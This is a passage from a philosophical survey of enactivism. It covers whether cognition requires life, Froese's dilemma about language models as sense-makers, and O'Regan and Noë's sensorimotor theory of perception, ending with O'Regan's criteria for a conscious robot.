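Di Paolo and Iizuka see no contradiction in designing a strongly autonomous artificial system, even though such a system has to make itself, if the designer works in a different way. The designer would provide a suitable material and organisation from which an autonomous identity forms, rather than specify the finished system.

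In *Wetware network-based AI*, Damiano, Fleres and colleagues (2026) propose building AI along these lines, using networks of chemical reactions instead of programs. They define sense-making as a chemical network's capacity to maintain its organisation and identity by regulating its own patterns of activity when its surroundings disturb it. They call a network that does this a "minimal cognitive system". Three of them, Damiano, Roli and Stano, also co-wrote Rubin's paper, so they deny sense-making to language models but would grant it to a suitable artificial chemistry.

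Their threshold is fairly low, since the definition does not mention a boundary of viability or expressly require the network to build its own components. Without their further condition that the network preserve its closure, an ordinary buffer solution, which resists changes in acidity, might come close to qualifying.

### Cells inside a computer

A programmer could simulate the laboratory cell from the previous section's numerical example in a few lines of code. When the number of components fell below the threshold, production would stop, but the computer would keep working normally. The threshold matters in the program only because the programmer wrote a rule about it, whereas a real membrane leaks when it has too few components.

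Di Paolo and Iizuka distinguish a model from an instantiation. An instantiation belongs to the class of things under study, while a model only has to help explain them, and it may do so by leaving out nearly everything or by failing in an instructive way. They apply this distinction strictly to the two simulated agents in their own paper, which set goals or develop preferences, and write that neither comes close to being an instance of autonomy.

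Functionalists point out that some simulations are instances of what they simulate. A simulated pocket calculator really does add, and if thinking resembles adding, a good enough simulation of a thinker thinks. Enactivists instead compare sense-making to digestion, which a program can model without breaking down any food. Their reason is that sense-making serves to keep the agent in existence, and a simulated agent's activity keeps nothing in existence. But enactivists are assuming that cognition is sense-making, which functionalists deny. The distinction between simulation and instance follows from that assumption, so it is not independent evidence for it.

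Rubin and colleagues make the stronger claim that no algorithm can exhaustively characterise how living things produce the conditions of their own existence. They call this an interpretation, and they accept that programs can simulate living things in many respects. In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands (2025) argue, by contrast, that where an organism reliably adjusts itself to stay alive, we should expect to find a regular mechanism, which we can describe as a mapping from inputs to outputs. They also ask what does the evaluating when a cell "evaluates" its situation. If a further structural change does it, that change seems to need evaluating too, and so on without end. If a blind mechanism does it, they wonder whether we should still speak of a mind.

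Enactivists can exclude simulations without winning the argument about algorithms, since a computer can calculate a planet's orbit without containing a planet that moves. The question about evaluation is harder for them because it concerns real cells. If a cell's regulation is entirely mechanical, then a cell differs from a thermostat in what its mechanism maintains, and the whole theory depends on that difference.

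Cellular automata are harder to dismiss than the simulated cell. A cellular automaton is a grid of squares, each of which repeatedly updates its state by a simple rule that depends on its neighbours' states. In *Game of Life*, the best-known example, patterns called gliders form and travel across the grid. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* describes an explicitly enactivist search for moving patterns that form by themselves and also recover when disturbed. The search starts with squares and local rules, without a ready-made body or sensor. The patterns it looks for exist on the grid itself rather than representing something else, and they would break up if their activity no longer held them together.

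The squares go on updating after the pattern has gone, but atoms also go on obeying the laws of physics after a cell has died, so this doesn't distinguish the pattern from a cell. Jonas's account of metabolism provides a better distinction. A cell constantly needs new matter and energy, whereas a pattern on a grid has no such need unless the programmer builds one in.

Thompson does not settle whether a pattern in a computer could be alive. He writes that artificial-life systems, as well as synthetic chemical ones, can instantiate the autopoietic organisation, but says they are not alive because they lack a metabolism and active self-regulation. If he means to include patterns in a computer, his objection is not that they are simulations, and it would be difficult for him to exclude a pattern that did regulate itself. But he also requires a living system to "physically" instantiate adaptive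 autopoiesis, and he does not explain whether the changing states of a computer's memory would count.

### Autonomy without a metabolism

Di Paolo and Iizuka suggest that an artificial system could be autonomous without being fully autopoietic. They worded their definition of autonomy so that processes other than metabolism could meet it, and they see no reason in principle why patterns of behaviour or social interactions could not. A roboticist could therefore try to capture values and self-determination at one of these higher levels. They conclude that engineers could model artificial autonomy, and perhaps produce a real instance of it, without building a system that makes its own body.

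The suggestion is cautious, since they say elsewhere in the paper that one can remain agnostic about whether nonliving autonomous systems are possible. They also think that a body that physically builds itself gives concepts such as behaviour and agency a firmer basis than a cycle of reactions alone, and that their definition may need refining to reflect this.

The suggestion still matters to whether a mind has to be alive. In animals, they write, metabolism enables the higher forms of autonomy without fully determining them. If metabolism is only an enabling condition, something else might play that role. But Di Paolo and Thompson later wrote that cognition depends constitutively on the living body. Someone who holds that view can grant that a robot is autonomous in its habits and still deny that it has a mind. They then need a requirement for cognition beyond adaptive autonomy, which Thompson's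 premise does not contain.

The suggestion does little to support the case for present-day language models, because their weights do not weaken with disuse as habits do. Engineers could make parts of a model weaken this way, but an enactivist might again object that the designer had imposed the decay.

### Responding to value and feeling it

Everything so far concerns cognition in the minimal sense. In his 2022 paper, Thompson asks whether sense-making also brings sentience, by which he means the capacity to feel things as pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral. He finds a gap in one possible enactivist argument that it does, which is that sense-making involves attraction and repulsion, these involve motivation and feeling, and every adaptive autonomous system therefore feels. The concept of responding to good and bad conditions does not imply feeling them. And as long as biologists can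 explain how a bacterium swims towards food without mentioning feelings, they have no compelling reason to infer that it has any.

Thompson considers attempts to close the gap with evidence. The psychologist Arthur Reber and the biologist František Baluška argue that without sentience a cell could manage only rigid reflexes, and bacteria behave flexibly. Thompson asks why regulation without feeling could not produce the same flexibility. Reber and Baluška also point out that anaesthetics stop some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia, from responding. But anaesthetics have many effects on cells, so the loss of response does not show that the drugs switch off feeling.

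Thompson does not rule out that bacteria feel. He withdraws the three reasons he once gave for doubting it, including the argument that experiencing something requires being able to form intentions about it. He now thinks he confused having a feeling with recognising the feeling as one's own. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith wrote that when you look at what bacteria do, feeling "just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson, who once watched Lynn Margulis's films of microbes with her, has no difficulty seeing it there. He argues that we need a tested theory of consciousness to find out which creatures feel, but that we can't test one without assuming something about which creatures feel.

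In *Biopsychism, Minimal Life, and Sentience*, a 2018 conference abstract, Thompson described biopsychism as the thesis that "all and only living systems are sentient". In 2022 he examined whether all living systems are sentient, but not whether only living systems are. The second question would have required him to assess robots that are not equivalent to organisms in sufficient detail, and he said that artificial sentience was not his concern. He therefore neither asserts nor denies that a lifeless machine could feel.

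The gap between sense-making and feeling does affect artificial life. The laboratory cell in the table could meet every condition for cognition, and its makers would still not know whether it felt anything. The gap makes no such difference for the software agent, because the agent is not a sense-maker. Thompson also remarks that sentience seems to be sufficient for sense-making, since things matter to a creature in so far as they feel a certain way. If so, anything that feels must be a sense-maker, and therefore, on his definition, adaptive and autonomous. A software agent that lacks those properties would then have no feelings. Thompson does not draw this inference, and it is only as strong as his tentative remark. Without the remark, the paper gives no reason to rule out feeling in a lifeless machine.

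### Froese's dilemma

Thompson asks whether attributing feeling to bacteria would explain anything that a simpler account doesn't. Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) ask a similar question about language models in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*. They asked GPT-3, an early large language model, whether it had had any strange experiences during the Covid pandemic, and it produced a plausible first-person account of anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus. They argue that much of the meaning of words lies in how people use them, and that this use leaves patterns in written text. A statistical model of these patterns captures part of the meaning and can recombine it in ways that make sense to a reader. They think this explains the output better than understanding or consciousness would, so they see no reason to attribute either to the model.

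This argument does not rely on the life requirement. Durt and colleagues explicitly decline to name anything that computers could never replicate. They also concede that progress in AI has made some older philosophical arguments outdated. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of early AI, argued that the real difficulty for a computer was knowing which facts are relevant in a given situation. Durt and colleagues write that language models often do know this in a practical sense.

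Froese later drew a very different conclusion in the preprint *Sense-Making Reconsidered*. It responds to a 2024 chapter on cognition by Adam Frank, Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser, who maintain that no AI system comes close to grasping relevance. Enactivists had long thought that only a being with a meaningful perspective of its own could be as linguistically competent as language models now are. Froese concludes that either language models are sense-makers although they are not alive, or such competence does not require sense-making.

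He thinks enactivists would give up too much by taking the second option. If a machine can converse this well without any sense-making, it becomes harder to maintain, as Frank, Thompson and Gleiser do, that human cognition is bound up with lived experience. He therefore recommends the first option and proposes that language models are a new, nonbiological kind of sense-maker, with their own embodiment provided by technology. This is a considerable change from his earlier position, which listed constitutive autonomy among the necessary requirements.

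The second option may require enactivists to give up less than Froese supposes. Linguistic competence could require sense-making somewhere without requiring it in the system that displays the competence. The models learned from text written by people who were alive and to whom things mattered. This fits both the explanation Froese and his colleagues gave in 2023 and Barandiaran and Almendros's talking library. It also preserves the link between human thought and experience, because a machine that learns from the products of human thought does not show that people could have produced them without experience. But the reply becomes less convincing as models learn more through their own trial and error, since human writing then explains less of what they can do.

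Other enactivists still deny that language models grasp language or meaning, but their arguments rely on life to different degrees. Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that inflated claims about the models rest on the assumption that a language is a complete thing which data can capture, and that enactive work on language shows otherwise. Their objection concerns what a language is, so someone could accept it and still think that a nonliving machine might take part in a language. Rubin and colleagues instead base their argument on organisational closure, and in August 2026 they still held that language models lack any intrinsic sense-making.

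Froese thinks Frank, Thompson and Gleiser's position gained much of its force from the past failures of AI. That support is now gone. The four-step argument at the start of this section is unaffected because its premises don't concern performance, but that also gives a functionalist little reason to accept them. Froese also faces a difficulty. Thompson defines a sense-maker as adaptive and autonomous, so fluent conversation cannot qualify a language model as one unless enactivists change the definition. Froese invites them to work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life. If they keep the idea that things go well or badly for a sense-maker, they will have to say what could go badly for a language model itself, rather than for the people who rely on its answers.

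## Sensorimotor enactivism: perception as a skill

Autopoietic enactivists ask what could go well or badly for a machine. Sensorimotor enactivists can leave that question open because their theory of perception starts from the senses, not from survival. Nerve impulses from the eye are much like those from the ear, yet seeing a bell is nothing like hearing one. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, trace the difference to what perceivers do. They argue that seeing is exploring one's surroundings using a mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, the laws by which stimulation changes with movement.

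An older answer comes from the nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller, who held that signals from the eye produce visual sensations because they travel along their own nerves to their own part of the brain. O'Regan and Noë ask what it is about those nerves, or that part of the brain, that makes the result visual. They raise the same difficulty for theories that link consciousness to neurons firing together 40 to 70 times a second. Even if this rhythm always accompanied experience, we would still not know why it should produce experience, since many things oscillate without feeling anything.

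### The same step in sight and hearing

O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers steering a submarine around the wreck of the Titanic by remote control when a sea monster scrambles the cables. Nobody on the surface knows which light belongs to which sensor, or what each lever moves. The engineers can still work it out by pulling levers and watching how the lights change. The brain is in a similar position, they argue, because nothing in a nerve signal labels it as visual, so the brain has to work this out from how the signal changes when the body moves.

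Suppose someone walks towards a loudspeaker 10 centimetres wide that is playing a steady tone in an open field. The angle the speaker takes up in their view is 2 × arctan(width ÷ (2 × distance)). If we treat the speaker as a point source, the intensity of its sound is its power divided by 4π × distance².

| Distance | Visual angle | Sound intensity, relative to 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.4° | 1 |
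| 2 m | 2.9° | 4 |
| 1 m | 5.7° | 16 |

Halving the distance roughly doubles the visual angle but quadruples the intensity of the sound. Other movements also affect the two senses differently. Closing your eyes blanks out the image, and moving only your eyes shifts it across the retina, but neither changes the sound. If you are facing the speaker and turn your head 30 degrees, the sound travels about 9 centimetres farther to one ear than to the other and reaches the farther ear about a quarter of a millisecond later.

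No single law defines a sense. If the speaker had a small lamp on it, the lamplight entering the eye would also quadruple each time the distance halved, so only the whole set of its laws distinguishes sight from the other senses. These laws also describe stimulation, not how things seem. To most people, a sound four times as intense seems less than twice as loud, so getting from the laws to the experience takes a further argument.

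Some contingencies come from the sense organ, such as the blank that follows a blink. Others come from the objects, as when a coin's outline narrows to an ellipse as it turns, or a jug's handle disappears behind the jug's body. Sighted people take these contingencies so much for granted that it is hard to imagine having to learn them. O'Regan and Noë retell the case of a boy who gained his sight at 13 or 14 through a cataract operation in the eighteenth century. When shown his father's portrait in a locket, he recognised a likeness but could not understand how such a large face could fit into such a small space.

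### A straight line and a moving eye

When you look at the middle of a long horizontal line, its image runs along a great arc on the back of your eyeball. If you then look at a point above the line, the image moves to a smaller arc, which would appear curved if the retina were flattened. The activity in the visual cortex changes from a thick bar to a thin, curved band, but the line still looks straight. On the usual view, the brain must correct the distortion by producing a second picture in which the line is straight.

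O'Regan and Noë think that the brain can do without the correction. If the eye moves along the line instead of away from it, the image stays on the same receptors, assuming that the line has no ends. A line that excited receptors 3, 17, 40 and 88 before the movement excites the same four after it. This would still be true if someone had scrambled the optic nerve, so that the activity in the brain looked nothing like a line. A blank wall produces no change whichever way the eye moves, whereas a line produces none only when the eye moves along it. The brain could therefore detect straightness from how its input changes as the eye moves, without containing anything straight.

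This shows that the information is available to a moving eye, but not that brains use it or that a line looks straight because they do. A cognitivist could write the same law into a program as a test for straightness.

### The feel of a Porsche

O'Regan and Noë also have to explain why mastering a law should feel like anything. They argue that the feeling of driving a Porsche consists of how the car picks up speed when you press the pedal, how it takes corners, how smoothly the gears change, and your confidence about what it will do next. An explanation of all these leaves out nothing about the feeling, they say, because no special flutter in the mind accompanies the driving. They hold that the same is true of seeing red, and conclude that there is no gap between brain and experience for a theory to bridge.

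O'Regan often illustrates this with a sponge, an example he takes from Myin. O'Regan and Degenaar write that the softness of a sponge consists in its squishing when you press it, so nobody needs to look for a brain process that generates softness. They hope this way of thinking will change the study of experience as biologists changed the study of life when they stopped looking for a vital spirit.

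You don't have to be squeezing the sponge at that moment, because the theory concerns potential action. O'Regan and Noë borrow a case from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay, in which a blind person holds a bottle still. Little stimulation reaches the skin, yet the person feels a whole bottle because they are ready for it to narrow if their hand slides up towards the neck.

The sponge example is persuasive because everyone knows how to squeeze a sponge. But softness is a relation between how far your fingers move and how much pressure they meet, and pressure on the fingertips also feels like something. The theory then needs laws for pressure, and for any sensations those laws involve. O'Regan and Noë accept this, since they deny that experience has a simple core. Someone who thinks the analysis must end in a plain sensation will not accept softness as a model for red.

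The laws for red are also hard to notice. A yellowish pigment over the centre of the retina absorbs up to half of the short-wavelength light, and the cones, the cells that respond to colour, thin out towards the edge. Glancing away from a red patch therefore changes the stimulation in a way typical of red. O'Regan and Noë use this to predict the result of an experiment in which a computer tracks a person's eyes and makes a patch red whenever they look straight at it and green whenever they look away. After training, red in the centre of vision and green at the edge should look like the same colour to that person. Nobody had done exactly this experiment when O'Regan and Noë wrote. The closest they found was a 1951 study by the psychologist Ivo Kohler, whose subjects wore spectacles tinted half blue and half yellow. The wearers apparently came to see colours normally, but Kohler described this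 only informally.

### What mastery requires

For O'Regan and Noë, mastery is practical. People with new glasses see the world distort when they turn their heads, although they could not state the law that the glasses have disrupted. Mastery can also be very modest. When a missile turns left, the image of its target moves right, and O'Regan and Noë say that a guidance system that steers accordingly is "tuned to" the contingencies of tracking aeroplanes. Hutto and Myin object that talk of mastery brings back the inner representations that enactivists wanted to remove.

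O'Regan and Noë require more for awareness. A driver deep in conversation keeps a safe distance from the car ahead without noticing that it is red. The driver becomes aware of the colour by using it in thinking, planning or talking. It follows that people are only ever aware of part of what their eyes take in, and that awareness comes in degrees.

An obvious objection is that people can see without moving. An eye movement takes about 150 milliseconds to begin, yet in one experiment people picked out a target picture from a series that changed every 125 milliseconds. O'Regan and Noë reply that a few familiar features may be enough for such a task. O'Regan and Tatjana Nazir had tested people on three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters, which vanished as soon as the eyes moved. People needed hundreds of trials to tell the symbols apart, and then often failed when one appeared half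 a degree from where they had learned it. This is good evidence that eye movements help people to learn new shapes. But people who had learned the symbols could see them with their eyes still, so any theory that required movement would be wrong. O'Regan and Noë require only knowledge of what movement would do, which is much harder to test.

Dreams raise a similar problem, since a dreamer has no scene to explore. O'Regan and Noë point out that dreams are unstable: writing on a card may change each time the dreamer looks at it. They suggest that the visual system cannot keep an experience stable without access to the outside world. This may explain why dreams are unstable, but it doesn't explain why dreamers have visual experiences at all.

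### A formal version

In *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013) noticed that the theory's central term, "sensorimotor contingency", had no precise definition. Some standard examples describe how any movement would change sensory input, while others describe regularities that appear only if the perceiver moves in a certain way. To separate the two kinds, Buhrmann and colleagues described the agent and its environment with coupled differential equations that link the following variables.

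| Variable | What it stands for | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| **e** | State of the environment | Its own dynamics and the body's position, **p** |
| **s** | State of the sensors | The environment, **e**, and internal activity, **a** |
| **a** | Internal activity, such as that of neurons | The sensors, **s** |
| **m** | Motor commands | Internal activity, **a** |
| **p** | Position and posture of the body | Motor commands, **m** |

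The dependencies form a loop because moving the body changes what the sensors detect. Buhrmann and colleagues use this loop to define four structures, which they illustrate with someone pinching a sponge between finger and thumb.

The *sensorimotor environment* is everything the senses would register under every possible movement. To find it, a modeller opens the loop by deleting the equation that relates motor commands, **m**, to internal activity, and varies **m** at will. In simple cases the result is a function, **s** = g(**m**), where **s** is the sensory input, and its partial derivative ∂**s**/∂**m** gives the effect of a small change in the command. For the sponge, pressure on the fingertips rises as the grip closes and drops to zero once the fingers are farther apart than the sponge is wide. This relation is the same for everyone with the same kind of hand, whatever they intend to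 do.

The *sensorimotor habitat* is the set of paths that an agent follows when the loop is closed and the agent's own internal activity drives its movements. Someone might squeeze until the resistance reaches a certain level, let go until the pressure has almost gone, and squeeze again. The sensorimotor environment allows this rhythm but does not determine it. Buhrmann and colleagues compare the environment to a room, whose walls limit what a person can do there but do not determine whether they meditate or exercise.

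A *sensorimotor coordination* is a reliable pattern within the habitat that contributes to a task. For example, the squeezing rhythm lets someone tell soft sponges from hard ones. If they always stop squeezing at the same resistance, their fingers might travel 3 centimetres into a soft sponge and 1 centimetre into a hard one. Stroking the surface lightly would not help with this task, even if they did it regularly.

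A *sensorimotor strategy* is a way of organising coordinations that the agent uses because it has proved better by some standard. A worker who sorts thousands of sponges a day might squeeze each one once, quickly, while someone who cared more about accuracy would squeeze each one several times.

These definitions clear up an oddity in the original theory. O'Regan and Noë had said that a broken missile still has "a kind of ineffectual mastery" of its contingencies. Under the new definitions, the missile may still fly in regular patterns, but these are not coordinations for tracking aeroplanes because they do not help it track any.

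Buhrmann and colleagues then tested the definitions on a simulated agent that slides along a line and senses only the height of whatever is in front of it. Its task was to approach narrow bell-shaped objects and avoid wide ones. The heights and positions varied, so it could not tell them apart from a single reading. Artificial evolution set the connections of its small neural network. The best agent swept back and forth across a narrow shape and slowly closed in on the peak, but moved away from a wide one. From the sensorimotor environment, the researchers could predict that an agent with left and right reversed would scan the opposite side of the peak, and it did. But to explain why the agent stayed with one shape and left the other, they also had to include its internal dynamics.

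The model is evidence that "the laws of sensorimotor contingency" covers several different things, and that a simple discrimination can depend on patterns the agent helps to create. It does not show whether the agent experiences the shapes. The definitions also don't explain how an agent acquires a skill. *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach*, a 2014 follow-up, takes an account of this from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described how children's patterns of action change when they meet obstacles.

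Strategies need a standard of better and worse, and Buhrmann and colleagues deliberately leave its source open. Di Paolo, a co-author, has elsewhere based such standards on self-maintenance, but the definitions work just as well if the standard comes from evolution or an ordinary control mechanism.

### Change blindness

O'Regan and Noë say that their evidence does not test the theory in the usual sense. They regard the theory as a framework that unites scattered findings, and accept that each finding could be explained in other ways.

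One of these findings is change blindness, which O'Regan helped to discover. People looked at pictures of natural scenes in which a large object repeatedly moved, changed colour, or appeared and disappeared. Such a sudden change would normally catch the eye, so the experimenters masked it with a brief flicker over the whole picture, timed it to coincide with a blink or an eye movement, or scattered distracting blotches across the scene. People often had great difficulty finding the change, even though it was obvious once they knew where it was. Eye recordings showed that they could miss it even when they were looking straight at it as it happened.

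In a related but more alarming study, eight experienced commercial pilots landed a flight simulator in poor visibility, with flight data projected on the windscreen. A large jet stood on the runway during two of the landings, and two of the eight pilots landed straight through it both times. In search experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people looked for one symbol after another in an unchanging display, up to 350 times, and got no faster. They searched faster from memory, with no display. Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen found in 1975 that people who followed one of two superimposed films were oblivious to the other, a result that Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris replicated and extended in 1999.

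O'Regan and Noë argue that people feel they see a whole scene in detail because they can look at any part of it whenever they like. The scene serves as a memory outside the head. Similarly, a refrigerator light seems to be always on because it is on whenever you open the door to check.

The experiments are strong evidence against a detailed picture that lasts in the brain and that people can consult at will, but weaker evidence against other kinds of representation. A brain could form one detailed picture before the flicker and another after it but fail to compare them, or it could form a picture and lose it almost at once. Wolfe himself thinks that attention binds colours and lines into objects, and that this binding ends when attention moves on. Someone who holds any of these views can accept all the results without accepting that seeing consists in mastery of contingencies.

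### Seeing through the skin

If the senses differ in their laws and not in their nerves, touch that follows the laws of sight should provide something like sight. Beginning in the late 1960s, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues tested this with blind people. A television camera controlled 400 small vibrators on a person's back, which reproduced a coarse image of the scene on the skin. People mostly failed to identify objects while the camera was still, but succeeded once they could move it themselves. With practice, they located the objects in front of them instead of on their skin. They had no trouble switching when the vibrators were moved from the back to the forehead. When someone used the zoom to expand the image without warning, one trained user threw up his arms and leaned backwards to avoid an object in front of him, although the vibrators were on his back.

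A later device, by Charles Lenay and his colleagues, has a single light sensor on the finger, which triggers a beep or a vibration whenever it points at a lamp. This is enough to judge distance if the user moves correctly. Someone who shifts their hand 20 centimetres sideways must turn it about 11 degrees to keep pointing at a lamp 1 metre away, but only about 4 degrees for a lamp 3 metres away. Users soon stop noticing the beeps and report objects outside themselves, even when the device is silent.

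These results fit the theory well and are hard to reconcile with the idea that the nerves alone determine where a sensation seems to be. It is less clear whether the users see. Bach-y-Rita put the word "see" in quotation marks, partly because users felt nothing when they were first able to examine pictures of people they loved. O'Regan and Noë reply that the device provides some of the many aspects of seeing, and that emotional responses may depend on sensations from when an attachment formed.

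The camera comparison also changed two things, because a fixed camera gave people both no control and a poorer set of views. A cognitivist can say that moving the camera gave the brain better data, and a record of the movements, from which to build a model of the room. *Perception as self-organizing interaction* (2026) cites more recent work with tools, virtual environments and altered feedback, in which experience changed when the contingencies did. Theorists who believe in internal models would expect this too, since the brain would have to update its model.

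Experiments with reversing spectacles are harder to explain if the brain builds one unified picture of the world. After 18 days, one of Kohler's subjects saw traffic on the correct side of the street, while number plates still looked like mirror writing. O'Regan and Noë explain this by treating reading and judging left from right as separate skills that adapt at different rates. A brain with several partial models could show the same pattern, so the experiments rule out only the single picture.

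### Colours and reflecting surfaces

The most quantitative evidence concerns colour. In *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, Philipona and O'Regan (2006) asked why red or blue seems elementary while yellowish green does not. They looked for the answer in how surfaces change light.

The eye has three kinds of cone, so three numbers describe its response to any light. For each surface, a 3 × 3 matrix converts the numbers for the light falling on it into the numbers for the light it reflects. For most surfaces, one can split the incoming light into three components, each of which the surface multiplies by its own factor. The components are the matrix's eigenvectors, and the factors are its eigenvalues.

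Suppose surface P reflects three components of light by factors of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.04, and surface Q reflects them by factors of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Using the same components for both surfaces is a simplification. One light has the values (100, 100, 100) and another has (60, 100, 140). P reflects (80, 5, 4) under the first light and (48, 5, 5.6) under the second, so nearly all the variation is in one number. Q reflects (60, 50, 40) and (36, 50, 56), which vary in more than one number. Philipona and O'Regan call a surface like P singular because the light it reflects varies in a simpler way from one illumination to another.

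They calculated how singular each chip in a standard set of coloured chips is, and compared the results with the World Color Survey, in which about 2,640 speakers of 110 languages picked the best examples of their colour words. In the table, the letters give a chip's lightness and the numbers show which of 40 hues it has.

| Colour | Chip most often chosen | Speakers who chose it | Most singular chip |
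|---|---|---|---|
| Red | G1 | 668 | G2 |
| Yellow | C9 | 752 | C9 |
| Green | F17 | 351 | F16 |
| Blue | F29 | 253 | H31 |

The match is impressive for a calculation that includes no brain processes beyond the retina. In *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, the philosophers Johnson and Wright question its significance because the components differ from one surface to the next and may not correspond to anything physically meaningful. A baker could likewise claim to make a cake from a single ingredient, a mixture of flour, butter, sugar, eggs, milk and baking powder. They also note that the two blue chips are farther apart than Philipona and O'Regan said, that nobody had measured the overall fit statistically, and that only 38 of the 110 languages have basic words for all four colours.

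They also criticise the index of singularity, which compares the factors with one another, and suggest using the smallest factor instead. This criticism seems weaker, because a very dark surface has three small factors, so this measure would count it as singular just because it is dark. In *Reply to Johnson and Wright*, Philipona and O'Regan replied that the whole critique rested on a grave misunderstanding of their purpose, their results and some elementary mathematics. The point about the 38 languages still limits the claim. Singularity may help to explain where people place the best red or blue when their language has a word for it, but many languages lack one of the four words.

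In *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities*, Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015) repeated the calculation under many more conditions. The correlation depended on how the surfaces reflect light, and it held for a wide range of artificial lights and even for sensors fundamentally unlike human cones.

This makes the finding more robust but less distinctively sensorimotor. If almost any sensor would reveal the same four colours, the pattern owes little to the human body. Movement matters only because, as Witzel and colleagues point out, daylight usually changes slowly, while a person can quickly change an object's illumination by tilting it or carrying it out of the shade. None of the calculations included movement. A brain that stored statistics about reflecting surfaces could single out the same colours.

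### How O'Regan's and Noë's theories differ

After 2001 O'Regan and Noë took the theory in different directions. O'Regan continued, as in the colour research, to define contingencies as relations between the states of sensors and motor organs, which a physicist could measure without asking how anything looks. According to Ward and colleagues, Noë moved in 2004 to the level of the whole person. He argued that a plate looks round to you because you have a practical understanding of how its elliptical appearance would change if you moved around it.

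Noë therefore explains one way the plate looks, round, through another way it looks, elliptical from the viewer's position. This is reasonable in a theory of how we perceive shapes, but it assumes that the plate looks some way to someone. O'Regan avoids this circularity by starting from sensors and muscles, but he then has to show that laws about them are enough to explain why the plate looks any way at all.

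Noë's theory covers only perceptual experience, whereas O'Regan's extends to consciousness in general and to what gives sensations their feel.

Neither derives his account of perception from the organisation of life. Degenaar and O'Regan (2015), in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, accept that animals' perceptual skills may depend on self-maintenance, but they hold that self-maintenance matters to perceptual experience only through its effects on those skills and on the behaviour that expresses them. They say that an exact copy of you, except that its toenails did not grow, would still have your perceptual consciousness. They treat metabolism the same way unless removing it would change what the perceiver can do. An autopoietic enactivist can agree about toenails but insist that metabolism is different. Thompson (2005), in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*,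 objects that the sensorimotor account lacks a subject to whom the skills belong.

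## Whether a robot could be conscious on the sensorimotor theory

If self-maintenance matters to perception only because of what it lets a perceiver do, then a machine with the same abilities should perceive too. O'Regan accepts this, and in *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness* he asks what engineers would need to add to a robot before it could genuinely feel a touch, experience red or suffer pain. He answers that the robot must interact with the world in certain ways, which determine what its sensations are like. It must also have a certain kind of access to these interactions, which determines whether it is conscious of them.

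### What sensing has that thinking lacks

The laws of touch differ from those of sight, but this doesn't explain why touching and seeing feel like something while digesting a meal usually doesn't. O'Regan therefore looks for objective ways in which sensing differs from thinking, imagining and the body's automatic processes. In a summary of his book *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell* (2011), he names four: bodiliness, insubordinateness, grabbiness and richness.

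O'Regan and Noë had illustrated two of these in 2001 by comparing a book on the table in front of you with a book in the next room. Bodiliness means that sensory input changes when the body moves. If you lean forward, the image of the first book grows, but your awareness of the second stays the same. Grabbiness is the tendency of sudden changes to seize attention. If a mouse nudges the book on the table, your eyes flick towards it automatically, because the senses can interrupt your thoughts. Insubordinateness means that input can change without your doing anything, as when someone takes the book away. Richness is the detail that the world supplies, which is far more than anyone can imagine at once.

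O'Regan thinks these properties make sensations impose themselves on us, and that this is plausibly what people mean when they say there is "something it's like" to have a sensation. A tune stuck in your head is also outside your control, but it lacks bodiliness, because turning your head does not make it quieter.

Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published the 2001 article, objected that a theory of consciousness has to explain why any of this processing is felt. The four properties explain why sensing should seem more forceful than thinking to a creature that already feels something. O'Regan denies that anything further needs explaining. On his view, the remaining steps in building a conscious robot are engineering, but if Harnad is right, the finished robot might still feel nothing.

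### A robot that washes the dishes

O'Regan's example is a robot that washes dishes with a sponge. Suppose its finger meets a resistance of 1 newton when pressed 5 millimetres into the sponge, and 2 newtons at 10 millimetres. When it presses a plate, the resistance passes 10 newtons before the finger has moved a tenth of a millimetre. The robot can tell soft from hard by dividing force by distance, which gives 0.2 newtons per millimetre for the sponge and more than 100 for the plate.

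On O'Regan's account, a human brain similarly forms a category, "soft", that covers many ways of pressing with different fingers and muscles. The person has access to the category but not to the details behind it, and O'Regan thinks this is why people find sensations so hard to describe.

The robot's interaction with the sponge also has the four properties. Lifting the finger ends the pressure, and there is always more of the sponge to explore. O'Regan imagines an insect inside the sponge brushing against a motionless finger, which would be insubordinate, and a pin pricking the finger, which would be grabby. For the robot to have grabbiness in O'Regan's sense, the prick must interrupt its planning. A reflex that withdrew the hand without disturbing the planning would not be enough.

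So far the robot has the quality of softness but is not conscious of it. It uses the softness, since it wipes the plate with the sponge rather than the other way round, but a person absorbed in a television programme can do the same without being conscious of the softness. Displaying a message that it was checking for softness would not be enough, because the washing routine could produce the message automatically. O'Regan says the robot would have to know what it was doing in a wider context. It would have to be able to turn its attention to the heat of the water, the sound of the television or the tiredness in its limbs, and to know that it could. It might also have thoughts about the task, for example that there are more dishes than usual today.

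O'Regan calls this higher-order cognitive access. He takes the idea from higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about being in that state. An obvious difficulty for these theories is that you can learn that a sponge is soft by reading about it, without feeling anything soft. O'Regan replies that someone who touches the sponge has access to many other facts. They can notice that they are using touch, that they are using their right hand, that the pressure changes as their fingers move, and that something might interrupt them. He claims that feeling the softness consists in having access to these facts together with the fact that the sponge is soft.

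The last requirement for a conscious robot is a self. Arrabales and O'Regan (2010), in *How to Make a Robot that Feels*, describe a conscious agent as having a notion of self, where that self accesses the fact that it is exercising its sensorimotor skills. O'Regan adds that programmers can account for both the notion of self and this access in computational terms. He concludes that robots with enough cognitive capacity "should be able to have phenomenal consciousness".

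| Ingredient | In the dishwashing robot | Have engineers built it? |
|---|---|---|
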